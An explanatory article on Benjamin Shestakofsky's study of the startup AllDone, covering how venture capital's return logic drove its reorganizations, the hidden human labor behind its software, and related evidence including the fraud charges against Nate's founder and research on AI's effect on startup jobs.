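# Benjamin Shestakofsky on how venture capital shapes technology firms, and what follows for AI

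## The study, the company and how venture capital makes money

Benjamin Shestakofsky, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that anyone who wants to change what technology does to people should start with how its makers raise money. He focuses on venture capital (VC), which is money that investment firms pool from outside investors and exchange for part-ownership of young companies that might grow very fast. He makes the argument in *Behind the Startup* (2024), a book about the 19 months he spent working inside a San Francisco company he calls AllDone. The American Sociological Association's section on organizations, occupations and work gave the book its Max Weber Book Award in 2026.

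Shestakofsky reports that at AllDone he met neither the arrogant founders nor the harmful algorithms that critics of the technology industry often blame. He believes most software engineers want to build things that are good for the world but have little room to do so in a startup that must reach its next funding round (a sale of shares to investors) to survive. In Penn Today's *‘Behind the Startup’ looks at venture capital and inequality*, he said that people who want fairer results from new technology should therefore "focus less on the design of the technology itself" and more on funding. If he is right, a kinder founder or a better-designed product will change little while the investors' terms stay the same. In *Structures of Capital and Sociotechnical Change*, Shestakofsky and Caitlin Petre (2024) argue more cautiously that finance is one influence among several on how technology develops,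 and that researchers have neglected it.

### Nineteen months inside

Shestakofsky used participant observation, in which a researcher joins a group, does its work and keeps systematic notes. After college, he had worked for a friend's startup in New York. The company's website crashed as soon as the *New York Times Magazine* published a feature on the startup. That left him curious about the difference between how startups present themselves and how they run.

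In February 2012, Shestakofsky was a second-year doctoral student at Berkeley taking a course in field methods. He got an introduction to one of AllDone's founders and offered to work unpaid one day a week in exchange for research access. Within a month, AllDone was paying him a part-time wage. A few months later he took leave from his studies to work full time for a year, as director of customer support and operations manager, and he left the company in August 2013. His dissertation, *Working Algorithms* (2018), describes how he took quick notes at his desk, began full fieldnotes on the subway home, visited the company's team in the Philippines three times and its team in Las Vegas nine times, and collected thousands of documents and e-mails.

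The job gave him a view that an intern would never have had. He carried instructions and complaints between headquarters and the two remote teams, so he could see how a single decision affected all three. He also answered the customer e-mails nobody else could resolve, which taught him something of what the telephone agents went through. He was given stock options too, which give staff the right to buy shares at a set price. Managers told him that his grant would be worth $1 million after four years if AllDone reached a valuation of $1 billion, which implies a stake of about a thousandth of the company. A valuation is what a company is taken to be worth, based on the price investors pay for its shares. He learned later that every new funding round shrank his stake, because the company issues new shares to the new investors and each existing share then represents a smaller part of the company.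 Even so, he admitted to Larry Au (2024), in *Q&A with Benjamin Shestakofsky, author of Behind the Startup*, that he sometimes caught himself daydreaming about riches along with his colleagues.

Because Shestakofsky was a manager, he rarely knew what the contractors in the Philippines and Las Vegas told one another when no manager was listening, though some former colleagues spoke more freely after he left. He calls his study an "ethnography of the managerial eye." His portrait of the Philippine team calls for particular care because he describes a culture of affection and gratitude toward the company, and people who need a job have good reason to show gratitude to a visiting boss.

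The same position made Shestakofsky responsible for the people he was studying. When the head of the Las Vegas team was deciding whether to fire an agent he calls Tanya, Tanya wrote to ask if he would hear her side in confidence. He wanted the conversation for his research, but as a manager he thought it would undercut the team's leader, so he passed the message on to the leader and never spoke with Tanya about it. Tanya lost the job and, as a contractor, could not claim unemployment benefits. Shestakofsky pressed executives for better pay for the remote workers, mostly without success, though he managed to give the workers advance warning of product changes. He concedes that by keeping his job he was "in some ways complicit" in what they suffered.

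The study's design has three further limits. Shestakofsky did his fieldwork with AllDone's own teams and not the firms that invested in it, so he learned much of what investors wanted from executives who were trying to satisfy them. He had no similar company without venture money to compare with AllDone, which makes it hard to separate the effects of VC from those of being young, understaffed and growing. AllDone also succeeded, whereas most venture-backed companies do not. Shestakofsky uses what sociologists call the extended case method, in which a researcher corrects or extends a theory by closely observing one case, and he does not present AllDone as statistically typical. A study of this kind can show how investors' expectations come to affect a telephone agent's working day, but it cannot show what share of startups this happens in.

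His research question also changed as he worked. He arrived to study office culture and employee commitment, then turned to the human labor behind the software once he saw how much of it there was. He put finance at the center when he wrote the book, though his dissertation had already traced AllDone's changes of strategy to investors' expectations.

### AllDone

AllDone ran a website where people could hire providers of more than 600 kinds of local service, including plumbers, wedding photographers, house cleaners and math tutors. A few recent college graduates started the company in 2009 from a shared townhouse in San Francisco, aiming to build an "Amazon for local services". The nationwide marketplace opened early the next year.

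A buyer who wanted a lawn mowed would answer a few questions about its size, the work needed and the date. AllDone passed the request to nearby sellers, and those who wanted the job paid AllDone a fee to send the buyer a quote. The buyer and seller then arranged the work and payment themselves, and AllDone took no formal responsibility for how the job turned out. By June 2013 more than 250,000 sellers had signed up. About 25,000 of them sent at least one quote that month, and AllDone was sending out five times as many buyers' requests to sellers as a year earlier.

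For most of the fieldwork the company had about 20 employees in San Francisco, nearly all of them men in their twenties from selective colleges, who designed, programmed and marketed the product. About 200 contractors in the Philippines, more than two-thirds of them women, did routine data work from home. Another ten or so in the Las Vegas area, mostly middle-aged women without degrees, dealt with users by telephone. The dissertation and Penn Today both give 200 contractors for the Philippines and ten more for Las Vegas, while UC Press' *Q&A with Benjamin Shestakofsky, author of Behind the Startup* gives 200 for the two places together. The dissertation has the more detailed breakdown by team. On either count, contractors made up about nine-tenths of the workforce, and hardly any of them held equity.

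Investors eventually valued AllDone at more than $3 billion, but during the fieldwork it was losing money. Shestakofsky and Petre report that its director of engineering told a colleague that the company "still loses a lot of money" and needed a story that would appeal to investors. A company can lose money and gain value at the same time because of how venture investors earn their returns.

### How a venture fund earns its money

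A venture firm raises a fund from outside investors, known as limited partners, and its own partners usually add a little of their own money. The firm uses the fund to buy shares in several startups. It makes money when it sells those shares for more than it paid, usually at the exit, when another company buys the startup or the startup lists its shares on a stock market. Unlike a lender, the firm receives no interest, and it does not rely on the startups' operating profits, which are often zero.

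A successful startup goes through several funding rounds. In what Shestakofsky calls the venture capital cycle, executives raise money, spend it on projects meant to produce impressive results, and use those results to seek a larger sum. Investors in the early rounds usually get the best terms because they buy when the company's prospects are hardest to judge. When a new round closes at a higher valuation, they may be able to sell some of their shares to the new investors. An investor's gain at every stage depends on someone later paying more for the shares.

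Venture capitalists expect nine out of ten of the startups they fund to fail, Shestakofsky told Au. Failure here includes surviving without gaining enough value to matter. The figure is a rule of thumb about investors' expectations, not a measured failure rate, but investors base their calculations on it.

A hypothetical fund raises $100 million and puts $10 million into each of ten startups, nine of which return nothing. For the fund to triple, the tenth must return $300 million, or 30 times what the fund paid for it. A tenfold gain would only give the limited partners their money back. Tripling in ten years is a return of about 12 percent a year before the firm takes its fees, so the fund needs a thirtyfold winner to earn a return that is good but not extraordinary.

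The same invented numbers show how large the winner has to become. If $10 million bought a fifth of the company, the fund valued the whole company at $50 million. If later rounds dilute that fifth to a tenth, the company must be worth $3 billion at its exit for the fund's share to be worth $300 million. A company that grew steadily to $150 million would be considered a good business almost anywhere else, but it would add little to this fund's returns.

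A fund's partners and a company's staff can therefore reasonably want different things. Suppose one of the ten startups has two plans to choose from. The cautious plan is certain to double the fund's $10 million. The risky plan has one chance in ten of multiplying it by 40 and otherwise leaves nothing. On average the risky plan brings the fund $40 million and the cautious one $20 million. The fund can absorb a failure because it owns nine other companies, but each employee has only one job. In an excerpt from the book, Fast Company's *The Venture Capitalism’s impact on work* (2024), Shestakofsky says that startup workers in general cannot spread their risk as investors do, though some share the investors' dream of a huge payout.

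His real example of a winner is Airbnb, the home-rental company. The venture firm Sequoia Capital first invested $585,000 in it, and after Airbnb listed on the stock market that stake was worth more than $4 billion, a gain of nearly 7,000 times. One such holding would repay all the money in 40 funds the size of the invented one. Airbnb is an extreme case and a poor guide to what an ordinary venture investment earns, but it shows why a firm will accept so many losses for the chance of finding another like it.

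### Venture capitalism and other kinds of investor pressure

Shestakofsky uses the term "venture capitalism" for the way of managing a company that goes with venture capital investment. Managers put rapid growth in valuation ahead of everything else, including profit, efficiency and the comfort of users. A startup that spends more than it earns will close unless somebody buys its next batch of shares, so its managers learn to run it with that buyer in mind. Shestakofsky notes that the venture capitalists who buy these shares have a legal duty to serve the financial interests of their own investors, the limited partners.

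A related idea is assetization, which means turning something into an asset that its owners hold because they expect its price to rise. Scholars of finance had applied the word to many things before Shestakofsky applied it to a company and asked whose work turns the company into an asset. In *The labor of assetization* (2025), he treats the engineers' experiments, the data work in the Philippines and the telephone calls in Las Vegas as three kinds of labor that together raised AllDone's valuation. "First and foremost, we have to think of venture-backed startups as financial assets," he said in Wesleyan University's *In a New Book, Alumnus Examines Venture Capital’s Impact on Startups*. The remark is too strong if taken literally, because AllDone also provided a service, such as finding plumbers for people, but it explains which goal comes first. He expects managers to drop a change that would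 help users but would not impress the next investor.

Shestakofsky agrees that every company with outside owners is under pressure to make them richer, but says the useful question is how a given kind of owner gets paid. Since the 1970s, shareholders of large American corporations have pushed executives to treat the share price as the measure of success. Executives responded with layoffs, outsourcing and buybacks, in which a company purchases its own shares and so raises the price of the rest. According to the excerpt in Fast Company, listed companies spent more than $3.8 trillion on buybacks during the 2010s. These corporations already have working businesses, so their managers can please shareholders by getting more cash out of them. A young startup has little cash to extract, and its investors are paying for what it might become.

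Venture capital contrasts even more sharply with buyouts. It is technically a branch of private equity, the trade in ownership stakes that are not listed on a stock market, but "private equity" more often brings to mind firms that take over whole established companies. *Private Equity and the Demise of the Local* describes these firms as financiers who look for undervalued assets to buy and quickly turn into cash. In a leveraged buyout, the firm borrows most of the purchase price, and the acquired company must usually carry the debt. Interest is due from the start, so managers look for savings at once. A report on private equity by WORC (2024) likens the buyouts of the 1990s to house-flipping, with firms buying run-down companies, slashing jobs and costs, and reselling the companies at a profit.

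AllDone's managers had no such reason to worry about small costs. Shestakofsky told Au that they were too busy pursuing growth to try to get a little more output from data workers who earned about two dollars an hour. Venture-backed companies prize flexibility as much as cost-cutting corporations do, but they use it to keep experimenting until something grows. Their founders avoid long commitments to particular people or ways of working, partly because they do not know what the company will become, and partly because they know such commitments would make investors wary.

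## How investors' demands kept reorganizing the company

AllDone changed direction roughly every six months while Shestakofsky worked there, and he traces each change to what the company had to show its next investors. Executives worked out which numbers those investors would want to see and made raising them the staff's priority. Engineers then ran experiments to raise those numbers. The rapid changes exposed things the software could not do or users would not put up with, and managers moved people and software around to cope. When the numbers rose, the company raised more money, and the new investors expected more.

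This cycle starts with valuation lag, the gap between what a startup has achieved and what investors must believe about it to pay a higher price. In *Bringing ownership in*, a study of how venture investors price startups, Peters (2026) quotes the book's description of the lag as "a temporal and imaginative gap" between investing in a company and making a return. AllDone's managers had to close that gap while the company was still losing money.

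Fast growth then creates problems that slow it down. Shestakofsky calls the slowdown "technical drag" when software cannot yet do what the company needs, and "trust drag" when constant changes confuse or anger users. In his dissertation, he called what appear to be the same two problems "machine lag" and "human lag". He wrote that the first dominated the first half of 2012 and the second roughly the next six months, while valuation lag lasted throughout.

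### From more users to more revenue

AllDone almost ran out of money before its Series A, the first of the lettered funding rounds, and more than 40 venture firms turned it down before one agreed to invest. When Shestakofsky arrived in February 2012, executives were using the new money to gain users and hire engineers. The four existing engineers were reportedly spending at least half their time on recruiting, so they built little. Even so, buyers' requests rose by almost 50 percent in the first quarter of 2012 and by another 75 percent in the second. Managers dealt with the slow pace of engineering by adding people. The group in the Philippines that matched buyers with sellers by hand grew from 30 workers to 68 in half a year.

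That summer Adam, the director of engineering, showed the staff graphs in which user growth was speeding up while revenue growth was slowing. Peter, the chief executive, warned that AllDone was spending more than it took in. He said that in a Series A "you're selling a dream", whereas in a Series B "you're selling a spreadsheet". He set a target of more than doubling monthly revenue within six months, so that AllDone would roughly break even. Revenue would have to grow by 4.1 percent every week, which compounds to about 2.8 times over 26 weeks.

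At the next all-office meeting, a manager told employees to think about what a Series B investor would want to see and what would scare them. Shestakofsky and Petre attribute this to Josh, the product manager, while the dissertation attributes it to Carter, the company's president. This is some of the best evidence in the study because a senior manager gave the reason to the whole office at the time, rather than to a sociologist years later. But Peter had also given a second reason, that AllDone needed more income in case no investor came forward, which is a worry for any company that loses money, whoever owns it.

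Engineers looked for growth through A/B tests. They showed a change to one group of users and compared their behavior with that of users who still had the old version. One test tried different subject lines on the e-mails that told sellers about new requests. The winning subject line made each e-mail look like a message from the buyer. Josh worried that it would confuse sellers and weaken their trust, but Adam thought that tricking sellers into opening the e-mail was for their own good. Another small change, to how strictly the software enforced the limit on how far a seller would travel, seemed to double revenue from one week to the next, which gave engineers good reason to keep changing things.

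Employees found it harder to win support for improvements that would take longer to show results. An engineer named Bill told Adam that he wanted to test features that would give sellers more control over their profiles, because he thought satisfied sellers would recommend AllDone to others. Adam replied that a company losing so much money needed "a storyline that's compelling from an investment perspective", and he did not think better profiles would provide one. He also pointed out that AllDone's visitors came from search engines, not referrals.

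Shestakofsky and Petre present this as a case where venture capital kept the company from doing something that might have served users better. Adam's first reason supports them, but his second would have mattered even in a company without investors. Nobody tested Bill's idea, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

### The end of the flat fee

AllDone's largest change of this period was to drop a monthly subscription that managers had introduced about a year before, partly to impress earlier investors. The subscription let sellers send as many quotes as they liked. The number of quotes jumped, which helped AllDone win its Series A. But by mid-2012 the subscription was holding revenue down, because a subscriber who answered 10 requests a month in 2011 and 20 a month in 2012 paid the same fee in both years.

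Engineers tested two replacements. The first charged sellers a commission only when they won a job, but AllDone did not handle payments between buyers and sellers, so it could not tell whether sellers were honestly reporting the jobs they won. The second let buyers immediately purchase a fixed package, such as four hours of a DJ's time, but few were interested. Managers settled on "coins", which sellers would buy from AllDone and spend each time they sent a quote.

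This raised prices steeply for active sellers. Wesleyan University's article on the book puts the increase at more than five times, and Penn Today reports that some sellers might have to pay ten times as much. Both figures fit an e-mail Adam wrote at the time, which said AllDone had to get people to pay "5-10x as much" for the same thing.

Managers first tried announcing the change by e-mail to 11 sellers and got five negative replies. Adam then suggested telephoning the most valuable subscribers, so Carol, who led the Las Vegas team, and a colleague made nearly 100 trial calls. Most of the sellers were furious, and some accused AllDone of greed or of preparing to list on the stock market. Shestakofsky warned Adam and Josh that the calls had been "brutal". Adam was more interested in Carol's news that most of the sellers had agreed to try coins after a long conversation, and he concluded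 that the calls were a good use of the phone team.

During about four months of trials, managers made coins cheaper, wrote a new refund policy and cut the number of sellers who could quote on a single request from ten to five. Then the ten Las Vegas agents, most of them earning $10 an hour, contacted nearly 5,000 subscribers over five weeks. Sellers insulted them for eight hours a day, and Shestakofsky writes that every agent ended up in tears. The coin software worked well enough, but AllDone's growth now depended on sellers accepting it, and managers relied on the agents to overcome that trust drag.

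Revenue climbed even though half of the sellers who used to send five or more quotes a month stopped sending any. If the remaining half send as many quotes as before at five times the price, they pay two and a half times what the whole group paid before.

AllDone still had not reached its goal of breaking even. But it had a graph showing that revenue turned upward after the switch to coins, and executives could argue that revenue would keep rising. A prestigious venture firm that Shestakofsky calls Goalpost invested $12.5 million in the Series B. Years later, executives still regarded the end of subscriptions as the most important moment in the company's history.

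Investors' demands help explain why AllDone adopted a subscription fee and then dropped it so soon. Subscriptions helped when managers needed to show investors a busy marketplace, and coins helped when they needed to show rising revenue. Almost any owner, though, would have wanted to replace a fee that brought in nothing extra as demand grew.

### New gaps, new managers and the move to Utah

The coin system soon caused new problems. When sellers paid by subscription, they often sent a quote just to ask a buyer for details, at no extra cost. With coins, they had to pay to answer requests that might turn out to be useless. Engineers added a free way to ask questions, but some sellers used it to share their phone numbers and avoid the fee. When engineers filtered out the numbers, sellers spelled them out in words. Eventually, managers had workers in the Philippines check every question and answer,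 day and night.

Goalpost provided advice along with its money. Tom, its lead adviser to AllDone, described what the firm tells all its companies to expect after a Series B. Jobs would become narrower, and AllDone would hire experienced outsiders, some of whom would outrank existing staff. Adam told colleagues that investors like Goalpost had no interest in a sale for $100 million and wanted a stock-market listing. Executives planned to expand the San Francisco office from 20 people to 50. They replaced Shestakofsky with Jennifer, a former management consultant who had run operations at another startup, and she took charge of the remote teams.

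In his dissertation, Shestakofsky calls the problem of this third phase "organizational lag", meaning that the company's informal way of working no longer matched what its investors expected. He also cites general theories of entrepreneurship in which the move to specialists and formal procedures is a normal stage of growth, so Goalpost may have hastened a change that would have come anyway.

As part of the reorganization, managers began testing a phone team near Salt Lake City, Utah, early in 2014 and closed the Las Vegas team in August. For the Utah office, they hired an experienced support team that another startup was laying off and gave it higher pay and better benefits than the Las Vegas agents had received. The office soon had more than 100 workers, and by 2017 about 250. Carter said that people in Utah had fewer distractions, and Shestakofsky reports that executives considered them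 better educated and more capable. Saving on wages cannot explain the move. Managers had decided that keeping users' trust was worth spending more on support workers, but they spent the money on a new team instead of the Las Vegas agents.

AllDone later raised more than $250 million over three more rounds. Shestakofsky's 2018 dissertation gives the company's valuation as more than $1 billion, and a later Penn Today article gives it as more than $3 billion.

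### Chartbeat and the wider evidence

Petre found a related pressure at Chartbeat, a startup that sold news organizations live data about their readers. She began six months of observation and interviews there in 2013, more than a year after its Series B. Some clients wanted help deciding what to do with the data, and some people at the company were interested in selling that advice. One employee explained that consulting companies do not raise venture capital because there is "no multiplier on your value".

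A software company can sell the same program to another customer at little extra cost, whereas a consultant has to work another hour to earn another hour's fee. Investors may therefore pay many times a software company's current revenue in the hope that sales will soar. Chartbeat's clients mostly had to interpret the numbers themselves, and Petre reports that confusion, power struggles and low morale often followed in their newsrooms.

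Chartbeat's staff focused on features that would discourage clients from canceling. One was a dial that appeared to break when a site's traffic was exceptionally high, which gave journalists a reason to celebrate. Shestakofsky and Petre connect this focus to investors' interest in a higher valuation, but any subscription business wants to keep its subscribers. The employee's remark about consulting is stronger evidence of investors' influence, because clients were asking for the service and the employee named venture funding as the obstacle. The remark also complicates the story of constant reorganization, since investors' expectations pushed AllDone's managers to keep changing the business but discouraged a change that Chartbeat's customers wanted.

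Franziska Cooiman uses the term "imprinting" for the way investors use their position to shape companies according to their own logic. Investors have legal tools for this, including board seats, shares with special rights and money that they pay out only on certain conditions. They also offer advice and contacts, as Tom did at AllDone.

A company's need for cash adds to the pressure even when investors give no instructions. Peters summarizes Cooiman as arguing that founders and employees may lose their drive if new share sales leave them with too little of the company, so its valuation has to rise as it raises more money. AllDone sold $12.5 million of new shares. A sale of that size would give buyers a quarter of a company valued at $50 million, including the new money, but only a tenth of one valued at $125 million.

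Peters considers AllDone a detailed example of imprinting, but he doubts that high valuations prove investors are powerful. He interviewed 19 early-stage venture investors in London in 2021 and concluded that funds had competed fiercely for shares during the cheap-money years of the 2010s. A few funds made enormous gains, but most failed to deliver the returns they had promised. He argues that investors' power over startups changes with economic conditions, which is a reason not to assume that AllDone's experience in 2012 and 2013 would hold in other periods. Conditions also differ between companies. More than 40 firms had rejected AllDone even though money was cheap, and after those rejections its managers were likely to try hard to please the next investor.

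In *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market*, Bai (2024) linked about 39,000 venture-backed American startups to the online résumés of more than 700,000 college-educated workers, using data from 2003 to 2018. She compared local markets, each consisting of one industry in one metropolitan area. Investors may fund a market because business there is already booming. To help separate the effect of the money from the effect of the boom, she predicted each market's funding from what its established investors were doing elsewhere in the country.

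When local funding doubled, startup employment rose by 39 percent and departures from startups rose by 44 percent. Most of the extra departures would be expected from a larger workforce, so Bai's results for individual workers are more revealing. When funding in a market doubled, people hired there at the time were 3.5 percentage points more likely to leave within two years, an increase of 8.5 percent over the average. Scientists, engineers and other technical workers also advanced more slowly, losing about nine months' progress over five years.

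Bai thinks these jobs were shorter mainly because startups that get their first funding during a boom are more likely to fail. But AllDone survived, and she did not measure how often surviving companies reorganize. Her sample also excludes people without degrees, which leaves out most of the Las Vegas agents. She provides good evidence that the supply of venture money affects how long startup jobs last, but she does not test the chain of events that Shestakofsky describes.

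A marketplace that grew without venture money, as Craigslist did, would have faced some of AllDone's problems. It would have had to cover its costs and respond to rivals and to sellers who dodged its fees. Shestakofsky himself says that competition for customers and customers' ingenuity keep organizations changing. But the managers of such a marketplace could hardly have spent years losing money to attract users and then raised some prices at least fivefold. Venture capital therefore explains the order and speed of AllDone's changes better than it explains why the company changed at all.

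In a highly favorable review of the book, Nathan Schneider of the University of Colorado Boulder asks how widespread these pressures are and how they vary across settings. Shestakofsky expects established firms in stable markets to rearrange their people and software more slowly than young startups. Testing that would require records of how often similar companies, with and without venture funding, change their goals, prices and staff.

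## Cheap labor behind the software, and claims of automation

AllDone's engineers could have written a program to match buyers with sellers. They left the job to people in the Philippines because managers wanted engineers to run experiments that might raise the numbers investors watched. A good experiment could lift revenue within a week, whereas a matching program would only have saved the wages of people who earned about $2 an hour. The push for growth therefore created human work, which increased as the company grew.

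Shestakofsky recorded a dinner conversation in which Carter, AllDone's president, went through the Philippine team's jobs and said which ones the company would automate or abandon if it had no cheap labor. When he reached background checks on sellers, Adam, the director of engineering, interrupted to say that a short script could already handle them, but that automating them was "just not worth it because Team Philippines is so cheap".

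Low wages would tempt a company with any kind of owner, not only one backed by venture capital. In a post for the blog of CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study science and technology, Shestakofsky compared AllDone to Victorian factories, whose owners often preferred people to machines because people were cheaper and more adaptable. At AllDone, venture funding added pressure to move quickly, which made engineers' time too valuable to spend on work that people were already doing well enough.

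### People as part of the program

Shestakofsky uses "computational labor" for routine human work that supports a software system or stands in for it. AllDone hired its Philippine team through oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work. Managers in San Francisco wrote instructions for each task, exact enough that any worker could do it the same way. Shestakofsky wrote many of them himself as operations manager. Executives called the arrangement AllDone's "human machine". The team completed more than 10,000 small tasks a day.

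To make a match, a worker opened a buyer's request on a web page and deleted it if it looked fake, such as one from "Mickey Mouse". The page listed local sellers in related lines of work, the worker picked the suitable ones, and the software notified them. Buyers and sellers never learned that a person had made the introduction. In the first half of 2012, the matching team grew almost as fast as the number of requests, so each worker handled only slightly more than before. AllDone eventually trained nearly 100 people to make matches day and night.

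Shestakofsky calls this "reverse substitution", because people took over work that software could have done. Using people also made experiments cheaper. Bill, an engineer, wondered whether buyers would contact more sellers if AllDone showed information from Yelp, a review site. He had the Philippine team look up 9,000 sellers by hand, found no statistically significant effect, and dropped the idea without having to learn Yelp's programming tools.

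Other tasks really were difficult for the software of the time. Two dozen workers searched the web for the contact details of 50,000 journalists, politicians and others who might publicize a survey AllDone had run. The layouts of the web pages varied too much for a program to read them reliably. The campaign produced 50 times as many stories as a public relations firm that AllDone had paid $30,000. Shestakofsky says the campaign cost a third as much as the firm, but that seems inconsistent with his figure of 11,000 hours of work, which would cost $22,000 even at $2 an hour. Another team of about 50 wrote 50,000 descriptions of sellers' services a month, because search engines penalized computer-generated text.

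### The telephone team

The Las Vegas agents did "emotional labor", the work of managing other people's feelings. AllDone had needed little of it while it gave a refund to any seller who asked. About 20 people in the Philippines answered more than 10,000 e-mails a week, mostly by choosing from prewritten replies, and some users complained that a robot had answered them. Once managers turned to raising revenue, it became more important to keep sellers who felt confused or cheated, and the company needed people to talk to them.

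Shestakofsky listened as Carol, the team's leader, took a call from a furniture refinisher who did not know what a "request" was and perhaps not what AllDone was either. Carol explained the service from the beginning. AllDone had left most of that explanation out of its sign-up pages to bring sellers in quickly. Carol spent 45 minutes with another seller who called about a login problem, and she also adjusted the account settings and praised the seller's skill at making drapes. Agents sometimes used what they called "tough love" with angrier callers, asking whether the seller won every job outside AllDone.

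Shestakofsky told Au that a conversation of 30 to 45 minutes could do a lot to establish trust. At $10 an hour, a 45-minute call cost only $7.50 in wages. A wedding photographer paid AllDone about $15 to send a single quote, so the call covered its cost if it persuaded the photographer to send one more.

### Who gained

Remote contractors made up 92 percent of AllDone's workforce. Shestakofsky says they held no stock options, and he argues that they therefore could not share in the wealth they were helping to create. Members of the Philippine team worked an average of 31 hours a week, which at $2 an hour comes to about $3,200 a year.

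The Philippine jobs were monotonous, but many workers valued them. Shestakofsky told Au that AllDone "wasn't exactly the 'digital sweatshop'" people imagine. The usual alternative for graduates was a call center job, with shifts from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., commutes of up to two hours and abuse from callers. AllDone's contractors worked from home and rarely had to meet performance targets. A trained nurse he calls Malinda started at 3 a.m. and fitted the rest of the day's work around her two children's meals and schooling. Only a handful of the 200 contractors left in a typical month. In an anonymous company survey, contractors rated their willingness to recommend the job at 9.5 out of 10.

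A high score can result from poor alternatives as well as from good jobs. Contractors complained that AllDone gave them no health coverage, no social security contributions and no proof of employment to show a lender. Some lost hours they had counted on, and some asked for higher wages or a share in the company. Shestakofsky told Au that managers in San Francisco sometimes felt guilty about the pay gap, and that Filipino workers eased the guilt by treating the engineers as heroic job creators. According to Schneider's review of Shestakofsky's book, many of those workers came to believe that AllDone, which called itself a family, had betrayed its obligations to them.

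### Why a startup gains by looking automated

The investors' preference for software over consulting, which Chartbeat's staff had noticed, also gives a startup a reason to look automated. Suppose a startup hopes to handle 10 million orders a month, and each order that its software cannot complete takes a person six minutes. If people complete every order, the work will take a million hours a month, or about 6,250 full-time workers. If the software completes 90 percent of orders, the startup will need about 625. An investor who believes the 90 percent figure has reason to pay more for the shares, although customers may notice no difference. The startup can encourage that belief by improving its software or, more quickly, by hiding the work that people do.

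In his review, Schneider reports that when investors joined AllDone's platform to test it, remote workers secretly gave them more personal service than other users got and disguised it as the normal working of the technology. He does not say who ordered this, how many investors it involved or whether anyone bought shares because of it.

Shestakofsky told Au that technology companies "often propagate the fantasy" that full automation is imminent, and he reports in his dissertation that AllDone's users did not know people were doing the matching. A reader could reasonably infer that AllDone misled investors about the company's value, since anyone who tested the platform without knowing about this human work would think too highly of the software. But one company's conduct cannot establish that venture capital generally rewards startups for faking automation, and AllDone's investors also had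 its user and revenue figures to go on.

### Babylon Health and Nate

Babylon Health was a British company that offered a chatbot for self-diagnosis. *Venture capital, the fetish of artificial intelligence*, a study in the London School of Economics' research repository, argues that the chatbot's image as an intelligent "doctor in your pocket" played an important part in raising the company's share value. But the company collapsed because it failed to make a profit. The study supports the link between an AI image and a high valuation, and suggests that such an image can keep money coming in only for so long. It is weaker evidence about hidden labor, because a company can oversell a chatbot without having people secretly do the chatbot's work.

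The American case against Albert Saniger, who founded the shopping app Nate, is closer to what happened at AllDone. Nate promised to complete a purchase on any shopping site after a single tap. In 2022, The Information reported that workers in the Philippines had typed in a significant portion of the previous year's orders, sometimes hours after the customer tapped. Nate had not disclosed this to at least some of the investors it approached.

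In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Saniger with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each of which carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the office alleged that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed the purchases, with people stepping in only for unusual cases. It said the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center did the work. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the automation figures and called them a trade secret.

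The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, filed a parallel civil case. Its notice, *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), puts the sum raised at more than $42 million. In its complaint, the SEC (2025) alleges that Saniger told one investor the automation rate was above 90 percent.

The closest parallel with AllDone is the allegation that Saniger gave investors' orders priority so that the service would look seamless to them, reported in *The First Real Test* (2026), a note by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Saniger pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), and the charges against him are unproven. In June 2026 Quinn Emanuel described both cases as in their early stages, with a conference in the criminal case due on November 5.

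Nate's main selling point was its AI, whereas AllDone sold introductions to plumbers and photographers. A company can use hidden workers without committing fraud, but prosecutors object to what Saniger allegedly told investors about Nate's.

Companies also exaggerate their technology to people other than venture investors. Quinn Emanuel describes an SEC case against the former head of Kubient, an advertising company accused of promoting invented results for an AI product when it listed on the stock market. Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 to settle charges that they had marketed AI abilities they did not have. Exaggeration can be profitable wherever buyers cannot easily see how a product works. Venture capital gives startups another reason to exaggerate when they must raise their next round before the software works, but court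 cases cannot show how many do.

### Will the human work last?

In 2024 a reporter, Au, asked Shestakofsky whether automation would eliminate customer support agents, and he said he did not think so. His wider argument that human labor will stay relevant combines a claim about what software can do with a claim about how organizations behave, and one has held up better than the other.

In the CASTAC post, he predicted that AI would probably keep falling short of human cognition for the foreseeable future. In a policy brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, he wrote that computers able to reason exactly as humans do were probably "decades away, if not longer". These forecasts now look wrong. AI models can do nearly all the computational labor he described at AllDone. They can choose suitable sellers for a request, find a journalist's address on an unfamiliar web page, write fluent descriptions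 and answer a confused user's e-mail. They can also make purchases on shopping sites, as Nate promised to do, and write most of the software that a company like AllDone would need.

AI's ability to write software weakens the reason for reverse substitution. Suppose an engineer who costs $60 an hour needs 40 hours to automate a task. That comes to $2,400, which would buy 1,200 hours of work at $2 an hour, so a manager in a hurry might well leave the task to people. If AI cuts the engineer's time to four hours, automating the task costs only as much as 120 hours of the $2 work, and far more tasks become worth automating.

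Shestakofsky argues that managers use new technology to attempt new things, which opens new gaps for people to fill. This claim about organizations does not depend on the software of 2012. AllDone's later history is consistent with it. After he left, the company automated some of the Philippine team's tasks and gave it others, and the team more than doubled in size. Growth in the number of users could account for much of that increase, though, and AI systems can now fill many of the new gaps. The pattern will continue only if people remain better or cheaper than software at whatever the company tries next.

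In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) followed employment at 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021. They estimated the share of each startup's workers' tasks that generative AI could affect, based on its mix of occupations just before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They then compared employment at more and less exposed startups.

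A startup whose tasks were all exposed would have cut employment by 8 percent. The average startup's exposure was 31 percent, which implies a cut of about 2.5 percent if the effect is proportional. The losses appeared within two quarters and fell mainly on junior staff and people who carried out plans made by others. About half of those who left took around six months longer to find new work, and many moved to lower-paid jobs. But markets with more exposure gained 6 percent more new startups, whose hiring largely offset the losses.

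These results support Shestakofsky's view that automation creates jobs as well as removing them, though the new jobs did not necessarily go to the people who lost theirs. They also bear on his account of investors, because more exposed startups became more productive and were 21 percent more likely to receive venture funding. Investors seem to have rewarded startups that really did produce more with fewer people. Gupta and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that venture-backed startups cut jobs at a different rate from others. Their employment figures come from LinkedIn profiles and may miss contractors like AllDone's, whose jobs are most in question.

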